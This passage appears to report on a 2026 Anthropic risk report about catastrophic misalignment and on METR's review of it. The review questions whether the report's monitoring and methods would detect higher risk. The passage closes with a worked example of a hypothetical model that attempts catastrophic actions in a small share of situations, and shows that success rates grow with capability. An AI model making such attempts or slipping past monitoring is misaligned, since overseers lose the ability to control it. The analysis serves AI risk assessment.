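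In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It listed several weaknesses in the argument, including that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

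The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, better training may not be enough to keep it low as they become more capable. Suppose a model would attempt something catastrophic in 1% of the situations that allow it, and one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The chance of catastrophe in each such situation is then one in 100,000. If better training makes the next model ten times less likely to try, but greater ability lets half of its attempts succeed, the chance rises to one in 2,000, which is 50 times as high.
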